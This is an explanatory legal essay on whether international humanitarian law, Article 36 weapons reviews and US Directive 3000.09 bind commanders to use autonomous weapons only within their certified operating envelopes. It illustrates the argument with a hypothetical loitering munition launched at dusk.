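# Commanders' Legal Duty to Use Autonomous Weapons Only Within Certified Operating Conditions

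## Autonomous weapons, operating envelopes and the rules on attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Before a state gives such a weapon to its forces, engineers test it and officials approve it for use against certain kinds of target, on certain terrain, in certain weather and for a limited time. A commander in war may face different terrain, worse weather and far more civilian traffic than the testers did. Whether the approved conditions bind that commander, and by what rule, depends partly on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and partly on the orders and regulations of each state's forces.

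### How an autonomous weapon attacks

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The definition in the January 2023 version covers a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). A weapon that an operator can monitor and override still counts if it needs no further input to attack.

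After activation, the weapon attacks when sensor readings match a stored "target profile", according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and software compares the readings with the profile, which might be the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. This process does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC even counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas Directive 3000.09 excludes mines.

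Navies have for decades used one kind of autonomous weapon, the close-in defence gun, as a last resort against missiles that get past a warship's other defences. Its radar tracks approaching objects, and in automatic mode the gun fires at those whose speed and course fit the profile of an attack, because a sailor picking out targets one by one would be too slow. The crew decides when and in which waters to switch on automatic mode, and can usually watch and break off the firing.

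The other kind is the loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, homes in on enemy radar transmissions. It was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Its targets are comparatively easy to identify because a military radar's signal differs from almost everything civilian. Identifying targets is harder for newer munitions. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly use AI to pick out and attack targets with no radio link to an operator.

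In both cases the user chooses the conditions of the attack and not the individual target. Unlike a commander who orders a guided missile onto a particular building, a commander who activates a Harpy chooses a type of target, an area and a period, and will probably not know which radar it will hit, or when, or exactly where. The ICRC concludes that, since nobody will judge each strike as it happens, the commander must judge beforehand every strike that could follow, whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active. It adds that this is possible only if strict limits narrow what can happen.

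People disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Just Security points to the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve each strike, so a weapon that could be autonomous is reportedly run as a "semi-autonomous" one. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue for dropping the category altogether, because designers can add autonomous functions to virtually any weapon and it therefore makes more sense to assess each function than to regulate a class. That objection has some force here, because a test result applies first to a function, such as recognising a tank from the air in daylight, and a weapon may perform one function well and another badly.

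### The operating envelope and who sets it

A weapon's operating envelope, also called its certified conditions, is the set of conditions in which a state has tested it and approved it for use. It can cover the kinds of target, terrain, weather, light, amount of civilian traffic, mission length and software version.

Several groups set these limits, as the American arrangements show. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the armed service that develops an autonomous weapon tests it, trains its operators and writes the doctrine and procedures for its use. Lawyers check that the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon reaches the forces. Their approval covers particular algorithms, missions, operating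 environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, which together roughly describe an operating envelope. If a later version differs so much in any of these that it falls outside what the officials approved, it needs a new review.

Different officials approve the envelopes of different weapons. A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from sudden or massed missile attacks goes through the ordinary procurement rules without the three officials' approval, but a new munition that searches for tanks on its own would need that approval. The Directive may also change, because *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

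The Directive also requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or field, to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their "design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine", procedures and approval. This is the closest American policy comes to saying plainly that commanders must stay within the operating envelope. But it is a department's instruction to its own officers and does not bind other countries' armed forces.

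No treaty on the conduct of war uses the term "certified conditions". It covers three approvals, which different people give for different reasons. A lawyer approves the weapon as lawful to use in the review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. A test authority certifies that the weapon performed safely and reliably in certain trials. A policy official accepts the remaining risk on the government's behalf. The same limit can come from any of the three. A munition may be limited to 30 minutes of flight because its performance dropped after that in trials, because the lawyers doubted that a commander could foresee civilian movements for longer, or because an official wanted to start cautiously. The consequences of flying it for 40 minutes depend on the reason for the limit.

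Conn and colleagues suggest borrowing from civil aviation, where a certified aircraft is part of a system of regulators, manufacturers, maintenance crews and pilots, and accident investigators examine the whole system. They want developers to keep a record of each autonomous function, including its intended uses, its known risks and the limitations that commanders and operators need to learn in training. However, each state approves its own weapons and need not publish the limits it sets.

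### The rules on attack, and who must follow them

The binding rules of war predate autonomous weapons and do not mention them. Most appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States is not a party to it but accepts some of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty. Three rules matter most.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a hotel becomes one only in certain circumstances, such as while troops are using it. Distinction also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are attacks that are not or cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

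Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These steps are required only when feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances.

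The three rules contain no numbers and do not mention tests. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study that draws on a workshop of 27 legal experts, notes that IHL does not specify how reliable or predictable a weapon must be, for example by setting a maximum failure rate. Any link between a weapon's operating envelope and the law of attack must therefore be inferred from what a careful attacker would know and do, and states argue it differently. The ICRC holds that the existing rules already strictly limit where, when and against what an autonomous weapon may operate, though it also wants a new treaty to spell out those limits. The United States, as Bruun and colleagues report its position, accepts that a commander may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, provided that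 the weapon applies force only within its programmed target profile and a set geographical area. This reading is much looser than the ICRC's, but it still depends on boundaries set in advance.

The Protocol requires the main precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Bruun and colleagues use the wider word "user", which covers both commanders and operators. Directive 3000.09 likewise addresses people who authorise or direct the use of these weapons and people who operate them, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it defines an operator simply as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. For the duty examined here, a commander is anyone with authority over others, whatever their rank, who plans an attack with an autonomous weapon or decides to activate it.

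One attack can have several commanders. The United States has argued, in the passage that Bruun and colleagues cite, that different people within a command carry out different precautions, so one officer may decide whether a precaution is feasible and a separate unit may warn civilians. A colonel who approves the use of a munition in a sector and a captain who orders the launch are both commanders in this sense. The soldier who enters the coordinates on the captain's order is an operator, who also has legal duties but did not choose the conditions of the attack.

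### A worked example

The example used throughout is a hypothetical loitering munition. No state has fielded it, and its figures do not come from a real trial. Officials have approved it for use only under the conditions in the table. The reasons listed beside the conditions are ones the ICRC gives for autonomous weapons in general.

| Approved condition | Reason for a limit of this kind |
|---|---|
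| Targets: tanks and self-propelled guns (artillery on its own vehicle) | Both are military by nature, and few civilian vehicles resemble them |
| Terrain: open country | In towns, civilians and military targets stand close together |
| Light: daytime | Sensors may perform differently by day and by night |
| Duration: 30 minutes | The longer the weapon is active, the more the scene can change after launch |
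| Civilian traffic: at most 40 civilian vehicles in the 20 square kilometres it searches | Civilian vehicles in the area may set off a strike or be caught in one |
| Software: one version | A change in the software can alter how the weapon selects targets |

In tests, the munition attacked 95% of the tanks that its sensors detected and 1% of the civilian vehicles. How many civilian vehicles a 1% rate endangers depends on how many the munition passes over, so the traffic limit matters as much as the rate. Both figures hold only for the tested conditions. Nobody has measured the munition's performance at dusk or after a software update, which might be worse or just as good.

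The munition is fully autonomous because it searches for any tank in its area. Just Security discusses a similar case, in which a swarm of drones is launched at a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. Under the Pentagon's definitions, that swarm could count as semi-autonomous because an operator chose the formation, but only until the tanks scatter and the drones start searching for them one at a time.

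Designers can build some of the limits into the munition. A timer can end the flight at 30 minutes, and a map boundary can keep it over its 20 square kilometres. Directive 3000.09 calls for such features, under which a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended should break off or get further input from the operator. The traffic limit, however, requires someone to find out before launch how many civilian vehicles are in the area and decide whether the answer is good enough.

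Suppose a captain launches the munition at dusk, with about 70 civilian vehicles on the roads below, because a column of enemy tanks will be out of reach within the hour. Both the light and the traffic are outside the envelope. Whether the captain has broken international law, a military order, a safety rule, or more than one of them depends on what makes the limits binding on the captain, what the captain had to know about the weapon and the roads before launching, and who is responsible for the breach if the munition destroys a family's car.

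## What a weapons review approves, and whom it binds

Officials set the limits on the captain's munition in approvals they gave before any unit received it. Treaty law requires only one of those approvals, the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. If international law binds the captain to the limits simply because officials set them, the rule most likely comes from Article 36.

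### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state. A "means" is equipment that contributes directly to attacks without being a weapon itself, such as some targeting software. A "method" is a way of using a weapon. The article does not specify who should carry out the review, what evidence they need or what should happen to the result.

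Because of the words "some or all", reviewers can find a weapon lawful in some uses and unlawful in others. Poison is unlawful in every use, but most weapons are in this mixed category, and a state may keep them as long as it avoids the unlawful uses. A munition that recognises tanks well over open country but badly in towns is one example.

The ICRC's Commentary on the Protocol limits a weapons review to the weapon's "normal or expected use", as quoted in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the ICRC's handbook for governments. A state need not foresee every misuse, since troops could use almost any weapon in a prohibited way. The guide adds that a weapon's design alone does not settle its legality, so reviewers must also consider how forces are likely to use it on the battlefield. This means reading the doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures that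 go with it.

Under this test, if the munition's doctrine restricts it to daytime, reviewers will probably assume daytime use, and their finding that the munition is lawful will cover only that use. They will have neither approved the launch at dusk nor found it unlawful.

Lawand stresses that a state buying the munition abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. The buyer's army may fight in forests or in winter, and its normal use of the munition would then differ from the use the seller's lawyers had in mind.

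### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law still obliges them to review weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) sets out the evidence. The number of ratifications might show that states accept the duty as general law, but fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews, so most parties apparently do not do what the treaty requires. The practice of non-parties carries particular weight, and the United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel describes reviews as the best way for a state to make sure its weapons are lawful, but does not call them obligatory.

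Buchan also counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an earlier treaty with a review duty, which seems generous. In the text Lawand reproduces, the parties only reserve the right to reach a later understanding with one another about new weapons, and none promises to review its own.

Other lawyers derive the duty to review weapons from rules that bind every state. Lawand reasons that because states may not use illegal weapons, they must check whether their new ones are legal, and concludes that "arguably" all states must conduct reviews. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, a 2017 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, treats Article 36 as a restatement of the older customary duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith. The ICRC's factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* relies on the duty to ensure respect for IHL, found in the first article of all four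 Geneva Conventions. Buchan accepts this last argument in a narrower form, in which the duty requires a state to review a weapon before fielding it, and only against IHL, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study and covers all law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law.

The narrower version is more convincing than the claim that Article 36 has become customary law, because it does not depend on how many states hold reviews. The dispute changes little for an American captain, because the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted. It matters more in a country outside the treaty with no such policy, where a commander may receive an autonomous weapon that no lawyer has examined.

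### Approval on conditions

When reviewers find that some uses of a weapon would be unlawful, Lawand says they can ask for changes to the weapon or approve it on condition that the armed forces restrict its use. The restrictions should then go into the rules of engagement or the standard operating procedures. Lawand's example is a weapon with a very wide blast, which an attacker could hardly use lawfully against a small target among civilians. Its approval should include a condition against that use.

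Buchan gives two examples that involve autonomy. The first is an autonomous incendiary weapon. Buchan argues that the rule against unnecessary suffering prohibits setting people on fire with incendiary weapons, so reviewers should allow this one only against structures and empty vehicles. The second is a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Buchan would have reviewers give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only where it can meet the rule of distinction.

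These limits differ in legal standing. The ban on burning people would bind a commander even if nobody had ever reviewed the weapon. The "low speed, good weather" limit comes only from the test results, so someone has to pass it on to the commander and make it binding. The same is true of the munition's limits on light and traffic.

A typical weapons review may not set such limits. Colonel Damian Copeland, a senior lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024) that reviewers ask whether a weapon is lawful and capable of lawful use, and normally leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the people who use it. Reviewers could therefore approve the hypothetical munition without mentioning dusk or traffic, because a munition that finds tanks by day over an empty plain is capable of lawful use.

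Copeland thinks this is too little for autonomous weapons, whose software performs part of the targeting itself. Australia has therefore added a "functional review" to its guide for reviewers. The reviewers identify each targeting function that the law regulates, decide what standard it must meet, and examine test data from scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They may then find that the weapon can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. Lawyers would then, in effect, be setting the weapon's operating envelope. In March 2024 Copeland expected Australia to test the method over the following 12 to 24 months.

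Countries differ in what they do with a condition once reviewers have written it. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) put the same questions to nine governments for the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, and the answers that year differed widely.

In the Netherlands, a commission advises the Minister of Defence, whose decision binds the armed forces as a whole. Dutch reviewers cleared very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence, so a captain receives them as orders.

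American reviewers have less power. The attorney who reviews a weapon generally cannot impose restrictions alone, but may advise the department to issue rules of engagement (ROE), doctrine or training that would help troops stay within the law. The US government added that it writes ROE and operating procedures mostly for non-legal reasons, and that lawyers other than the reviewer may advise on them. An American reviewer's valid warning about dusk might therefore never reach the unit.

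Most of the other governments fall between these two. Belgium's commission only advises, though the Chief of Defence usually follows its advice. When it finds a problematic use, it recommends doctrine and training. In Norway, the minister or the Chief of Defence may set the findings aside. A German assessment is binding unless a higher authority overrules it, and it serves as a basis for rules on using the weapon. New Zealand's reviewers can attach limits on use, and their decision is binding. In Australia, which was not among the nine, reviewers can call a weapon generally lawful with "employment considerations", according to Buchan, but it is unclear from that phrase how binding the considerations are.

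Dutch reviewers do not usually consider a weapon's reliability, because the procurement process deals with it. So even in the Netherlands, where conditions bind most firmly, a limit based on how often a weapon fails may have come from someone other than the lawyers.

### Legal review, safety certificate and policy approval

Article 36 requires only a legal examination. Buchan points out that it does not oblige a state to assess whether a weapon is efficient, ethical, affordable or wise to use. States examine those matters too, but under their own rules and through other people. The table shows how the three approvals divide in the American system, where they are easiest to tell apart.

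| | Legal review | Safety and test certificate | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An authorised attorney, usually in the service that is acquiring the weapon | The service's test and safety authorities, under standards that Pentagon research and testing offices oversee | Three senior Pentagon officials |
| What it limits | Uses that would break international or domestic law | Use beyond the conditions in which tests support the weapon's performance | The algorithms, missions, environments, targets and countermeasures that the officials accepted |
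| To whom it is addressed | The officials who buy and field the weapon | The development programme and the officials who decide on fielding, with safety rules for the troops | The service that asked to develop or field the weapon |

Under Directive 3000.09, a US Department of Defense policy, the three officials need a preliminary legal review before development starts and a finished one before the weapon reaches the forces. They check that the legal review was done but do not repeat it. They can still reject a weapon that passed it, because they also check for test results from realistic conditions, adequate training and doctrine, controls that trained operators can understand, and a system for noticing when changes in the environment or in the weapon's use might cause failures.

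Policy limits can also be stricter than the law, and easier to relax. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that until then, senior operational commanders could approve the use of munitions above that rate. Commanders have no authority to approve the use of a weapon that a treaty forbids their state to use.

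Of the three, only the safety process leads to a text for the people who fire the weapon. The Directive calls this text "weapon system safety rules" and defines it as guidance for personnel on risks such as unintended death or damage. The legal opinion and the officials' approval reach the troops only if somebody turns them into doctrine, training or orders. Even then, the captain reads a single list of limits in a manual and cannot tell which approval each one came from.

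### Whether the review binds the commander

The wording of Article 36 suggests that the captain did not break it by departing from the conditions of the weapons review. The article places its duty on a "High Contracting Party", which means a state, when that state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. The captain was doing none of these things. When the Protocol's drafters wanted to address commanders, they did so, as in the rules on precautions.

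The captain may also never have seen the review. According to Lawand, a state need not publish its findings or show them to other states, although it should share its procedures with the other parties. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) adds that no international body oversees whether states comply. Even within their defence ministries, Belgium and the Netherlands open reviews only to staff who need to know. Lawand cites a Pentagon lawyer's statement that the public could obtain most US review reports on request, but the US government told Boulanin and Verbruggen that the records are classified. A captain can hardly follow conditions that stay in a ministry's files, and a foreign court would struggle to enforce them.

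A weapons review does not itself bind commanders, because reviewers have no command authority. In countries where the conditions bind the troops, the binding force comes from someone who does. In the Netherlands it comes from a minister's decision and the Chief of Defence's directives, and in New Zealand from Defence Force Orders, on which the whole review system rests. A Dutch captain who launched at dusk against such a directive would have disobeyed an order, while an American captain would have to look for the limit in doctrine, safety rules or ROE.

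A state that approves a munition for daytime use and then lets its army fly it at dusk has not reviewed the use it is making of the weapon. Article 36 requires the state to review the weapon's employment, and the Commentary's test is normal or expected use. Once units launch at dusk every week, dusk is an expected use, and nobody has determined whether it is lawful. Lawand's guide supports this reading, since it calls for a new review when new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the weapon has been purchased.

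The meaning of "method" supports the same conclusion. A new method of warfare needs its own review, and Buchan takes "method" to mean a lasting way of using a weapon rather than a unit's particular tactics. The Dutch make a similar distinction in practice. A commander's ad hoc choice of tactics goes to the legal adviser deployed with the unit, while lasting changes are more likely to go through the ministry's review of doctrine. Flying the munition at dusk as a standing practice therefore looks like a new method, but a single dusk launch because a column of tanks was about to escape does not.

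The reply is therefore stronger against a state whose forces habitually use the weapon outside its certified conditions than against a captain who does so once. A single such launch is close to the kind of misuse that, under the Commentary, states need not foresee. But if a government issues a daytime munition to units that fight around the clock and gives them no other means of stopping tanks, it can predict launches at dusk. Reviewers who assumed that every unit would obey the manual failed to examine a use that anyone should have expected. Even then, the failure to review the weapon properly is the state's, and the captain's own duty must come from another source.

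### When a new use needs a new approval

Each approval covers only certain uses, so a change may require a new one. Under the Directive, senior officials must approve a modified weapon again only if its algorithms, or anything else they accepted, "substantially differ" from those of the approved version by enough to fall outside the first approval (paragraph 1.2.c(2), repeated in the review guidelines at paragraph 4.1.a).

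The rule does not cover the captain's launch at dusk. Paragraph 1.2.c(2) covers "modified versions" and paragraph 4.1.a covers a "variant", but the captain's munition is the same machine with the same software. A new environment might be enough to make a variant, since the paragraphs list environments separately from algorithms, but they refer to the *intended* environment. A captain's decision on one evening does not change what the army intends the munition for. If the army rewrote its doctrine to allow launches at dusk, the intended environment would change, and the question would be whether the difference is substantial, a word the Directive does not define. Dusk might not be a substantial difference, but streets full of civilian cars almost certainly would be. Services that are unsure can ask a working group of Pentagon offices for advice. The captain's single launch falls under a different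 part of the Directive, which requires combatant commanders to use a weapon in line with its testing and approval.

The other approvals have their own triggers. The US Department of Defense requires suitable tests of any further change to the weapon after the first operational trials, to make sure no critical safety feature has got worse. It also requires the services to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests, even if the weapon stays the same.

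The threshold for a legal review varies by country. Australia's internal rules, in an extract released by its Department of Defence, require a review of any "new or materially modified" weapon before it enters service. Buchan also favours a test of material change. Under that test, making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a review, but altering software that guards a state's own networks so that it could pursue attackers into their networks would. British policy, as Buchan quotes it, goes further, requiring another review after any change in a system's use or capability. Read literally, that would include a decision to fly at dusk, even if the munition had not changed.

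Front-line troops now change weapons faster than these arrangements allow for. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them, and programmers write a software update to fix this. The update may have to reach the front within hours to be useful, and the enemy will soon try something else. McKee and Colclough see the same cycle of adaptation in Ukraine, where both sides are working towards more autonomy.

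McKee and Colclough explain that under the US Army's rules, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate its legal opinion. One office at headquarters then has to write a new one, and they doubt that it could keep up. They suggest letting lawyers in the field make a first assessment, or having headquarters review a basic version of a weapon and leaving later modifications to commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war. They also want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly, and in particular to decide when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires another review.

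The senior approval has a similar problem. The Directive requires proof, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, but it also lists algorithms and enemy countermeasures among the changes that can require fresh approval. Much depends on how broadly the officials approved the weapon. The update for tyres probably stays within the approval if they expected the enemy to disguise its tanks and saw tests of retrained software, but it may not if they approved one software version against undisguised tanks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

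Reviews in the field would save time, but their value is doubtful for weapons that use AI. Buchan accepts that a commander with a legal adviser can in principle carry out a legal review. But the commander and adviser may not understand the technology, and may have no expert to ask. Even developers cannot always explain why a system that uses neural networks acts as it does.

Suppose programmers loosen the munition's target profile so that it recognises tanks under tyres, and it then attacks 3% of the civilian vehicles it detects instead of 1%. The traffic limit would have to fall from 40 vehicles to about 13 to keep the danger to civilians the same. A brigade lawyer could understand the purpose of the update without knowing that the error rate had risen, because only new tests would reveal it. Faster legal opinions do not help much if the tests still take weeks. A unit that installs the update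 overnight is also outside the munition's envelope before it launches anything, because the officials approved only one version of the software.

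## Whether use outside the envelope breaches the law on attacks

Since Article 36 places no duty on the captain, the likeliest source of one is the rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I, most of which also bind an American captain as customary law. Because these rules do not mention tests, anyone who thinks that the launch at dusk broke them has to get from a limit in a manual to the wording of the articles. One way to do it is this:

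1. An attacker must be able to direct the weapon at a military objective and limit its effects as the law requires (Article 51(4)).
2. The user of an autonomous weapon can know this only from how the weapon behaves in the conditions expected during the attack.
3. The main evidence of that behaviour is testing, and the tests cover only the envelope.
4. Without other evidence, a launch outside the envelope is therefore unlawful.

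The ICRC's position comes close to this argument. Each step is true of some limits and false of others.

### Directing the weapon at a military objective

Article 51(4) bans both inherently indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate uses of other weapons, so the same weapon can be lawful to use in one place and unlawful in another. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) gives the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Scuds were inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert, and some did hit very large military bases without much danger to civilians. Firing them towards cities was unlawful, even though the cities contained military objectives, because the missiles could not reliably hit those objectives. Several experts at Bruun and colleagues' workshop thought the ban on indiscriminate use would matter more for autonomous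 weapons than the ban on inherently indiscriminate ones, because so much depends on where and how a commander uses the weapons.

The experts disagreed about how specific the "specific military objective" has to be. Some accepted a class of objects, such as any enemy tank in the area, while others held that an autonomous weapon needs one particular target. On the narrower view, the hypothetical munition is unlawful whether the captain launches it inside or outside the envelope, because nobody picks out a particular tank. The envelope matters only to those who accept a class of targets.

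Article 51(4) does not require a weapon to be free of errors. A captain can still direct a munition at tanks even if it attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it detects. At some higher rate this would no longer be true, but no treaty specifies that rate.

### What the user can know before the launch

A gunner who fires at a tank in plain view can check the target without knowing much about how the gun works, but the captain never sees the tank the munition will attack and so depends on how its sensors and software will process the scene. The ICRC therefore wants users to understand how the sensors and the target profile work, and whether darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect them. It points out that this already applies to guided bombs. An attacker needs to know whether a bomb is guided by satellite signals or by laser to judge whether dropping it is lawful when the enemy is faking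 satellite signals or laying smoke.

The duty to verify targets, in Article 57(2)(a)(i), supports the same point. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides that duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the attacker assessed. With the Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radars, officers decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon does much of the remaining verification.

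Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, concludes that nobody can finish verifying the target at activation, because nobody has identified it yet. The ICRC holds that the user must judge every possible strike by activation. This disagreement has limited bearing on the envelope, because even if the weapon completes part of the verification in flight, the captain still needs a reason to believe that it will do so properly at dusk.

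The word "only" in the second step is too strong. If the munition sends back pictures and the captain can call off its dive, that is a further safeguard, though a weak one when the dive lasts a few seconds. Knowledge of the place can also make up for ignorance about the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful where there are no civilians, such as against tanks in a remote part of the desert or when launched from a warship on the high seas, far from shipping routes. They add that the user must be able to confine such a weapon to its area, and arguably to a period as well, because few places stay empty of civilians.

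### Tests and other evidence

Past use, as well as testing, can provide evidence of how a weapon behaves. Bruun and colleagues describe a technically predictable weapon as one that performs as it did in testing, in earlier uses or on its training data. Earlier uses include combat, so an army that has often flown the munition at dusk may know something about its performance that the testers do not.

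A unit needs a great deal of combat experience to match a test, though. Suppose the captain's brigade has flown the munition at dusk before, with a second drone filming it, and it passed over 30 civilian vehicles and attacked none. A munition that wrongly attacked nearly 10% of civilian vehicles would produce the same record about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that the error rate at dusk is no worse than the 1% measured by day, the brigade would need to film the munition passing over about 300 civilian vehicles without attacking any. A unit that records only the tanks it destroyed has no evidence of how often the munition attacks civilian vehicles.

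Engineers can sometimes infer from tests how a weapon will behave in untested conditions, and this works best for weapons that follow fixed rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American AI policy advocacy group ARI, contrasts older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot with weapons based on machine learning. In the older systems, a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why, although these systems have still caused tragic accidents. Engineers cannot reliably predict how software that learns from examples will behave outside the conditions of its training.

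The time of day should hardly affect a Harpy, which identifies a radar by the signal that makes it a target. But if a munition learned to recognise tanks from daylight pictures, its makers cannot conclude by reasoning alone that it will work at dusk. If the captain's munition uses learned recognition, the third step is strong. If it compares radar or heat signatures by fixed rules, an engineer's explanation might count as other evidence, provided the captain received it.

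The approved limits may also be narrower than the conditions tested. Testers may have found that the munition performed just as well with 60 civilian vehicles in the area as with 40, and an official may have set the limit at 40 to leave a margin. There would then be evidence of how the munition performs with 50 vehicles, even though 50 is outside the envelope. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the thresholds that programmers build into autonomous weapons to be conservative in a similar way, and compare them to rules of engagement, which policy often makes stricter than the law. Some limits may have nothing to do with civilians, such as those that protect the soldiers who launch the weapon.

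This helps a captain only if the army explains the reason for each limit. A captain who finds only "at most 40 vehicles" in a manual cannot assume there is a margin, and has no better evidence about 50 vehicles than if the testers had stopped at 40.

### Whether missing evidence makes a launch unlawful

The absence of tests at dusk does not show that the munition performs badly then, so the argument for a breach depends on the claim that not knowing is enough. The ICRC holds that it is. In its view, a user who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike in those circumstances carries out an indiscriminate attack, much like "blind firing". On this view, a prosecutor or inquiry would not have to prove that the munition was unreliable at dusk.

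Other lawyers ask what was reasonable. Sari stresses that the duty to verify targets requires the right effort, not the right result, and that states disagree about how sure an attacker must be. The United Kingdom gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, and that the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a wrong identification.

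These standards concern whether a target is military, and applying them to a machine's reliability is an inference. But a sliding scale suits the envelope better than the ICRC's rule, because some departures are much smaller than others. A captain who lets the munition fly for 32 minutes instead of 30 still has nearly all the evidence that the tests provide, while one who loads untested recognition software has almost none. It would be odd for the law to treat both launches as blind firing.

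The sliding scale does not make the limits optional. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that a strike on civilians is not a violation if it resulted from an error that nobody intended or foresaw and the attacker had taken proper care. A written limit makes both conditions harder to meet. If the manual lists the munition's performance at dusk as unknown, the captain can hardly call a mistake at dusk unforeseeable, and will have to explain how using the munition then was consistent with proper care. Judges have relied on a weapon's known shortcomings before, as in the Martić ruling on rockets fired at Zagreb.

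A launch outside the envelope breaches the law on attacks if civilians or other protected people or objects are within the munition's reach, the limit concerns how the munition finds or strikes its targets, and the captain has no other evidence good enough for the risk. Depending on the facts, the launch may breach Article 51(4) or the duty in Article 57 to take feasible precautions. If any condition is missing, the captain may have broken an order or a safety rule without breaching these articles by launching outside the envelope.

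### Unlawful attacks inside the envelope

Staying inside the envelope does not make an attack lawful either. The attack must still meet the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b), and the officials who certify a weapon cannot judge in advance whether it will, because the military advantage changes from day to day. Schmitt and Thurnher note that destroying a tank that is firing on one's own troops gives a greater military advantage than destroying the same tank far behind the front.

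The risk to civilians can vary widely between launches inside the envelope, because the envelope does not limit how old the sighting of the tanks may be. Suppose the munition carries one warhead, its sensors eventually detect every vehicle in the area, and there are 40 civilian vehicles, the most its approval allows. On the munition's own figures, if the tanks have left before it arrives, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third. If ten tanks are still there and it comes across all the vehicles in random order, it will usually meet a tank first, and the chance falls to about 4%.

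The ICRC goes further. It regards an attack on enemy troop carriers as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, and it wants states to allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. A one-in-three risk seems to meet that test for an indiscriminate attack, and a 4% risk might. The ICRC's reading therefore casts doubt on the approval itself, which accepts up to 40 civilian vehicles, as well as on attacks by captains who exceed that limit.

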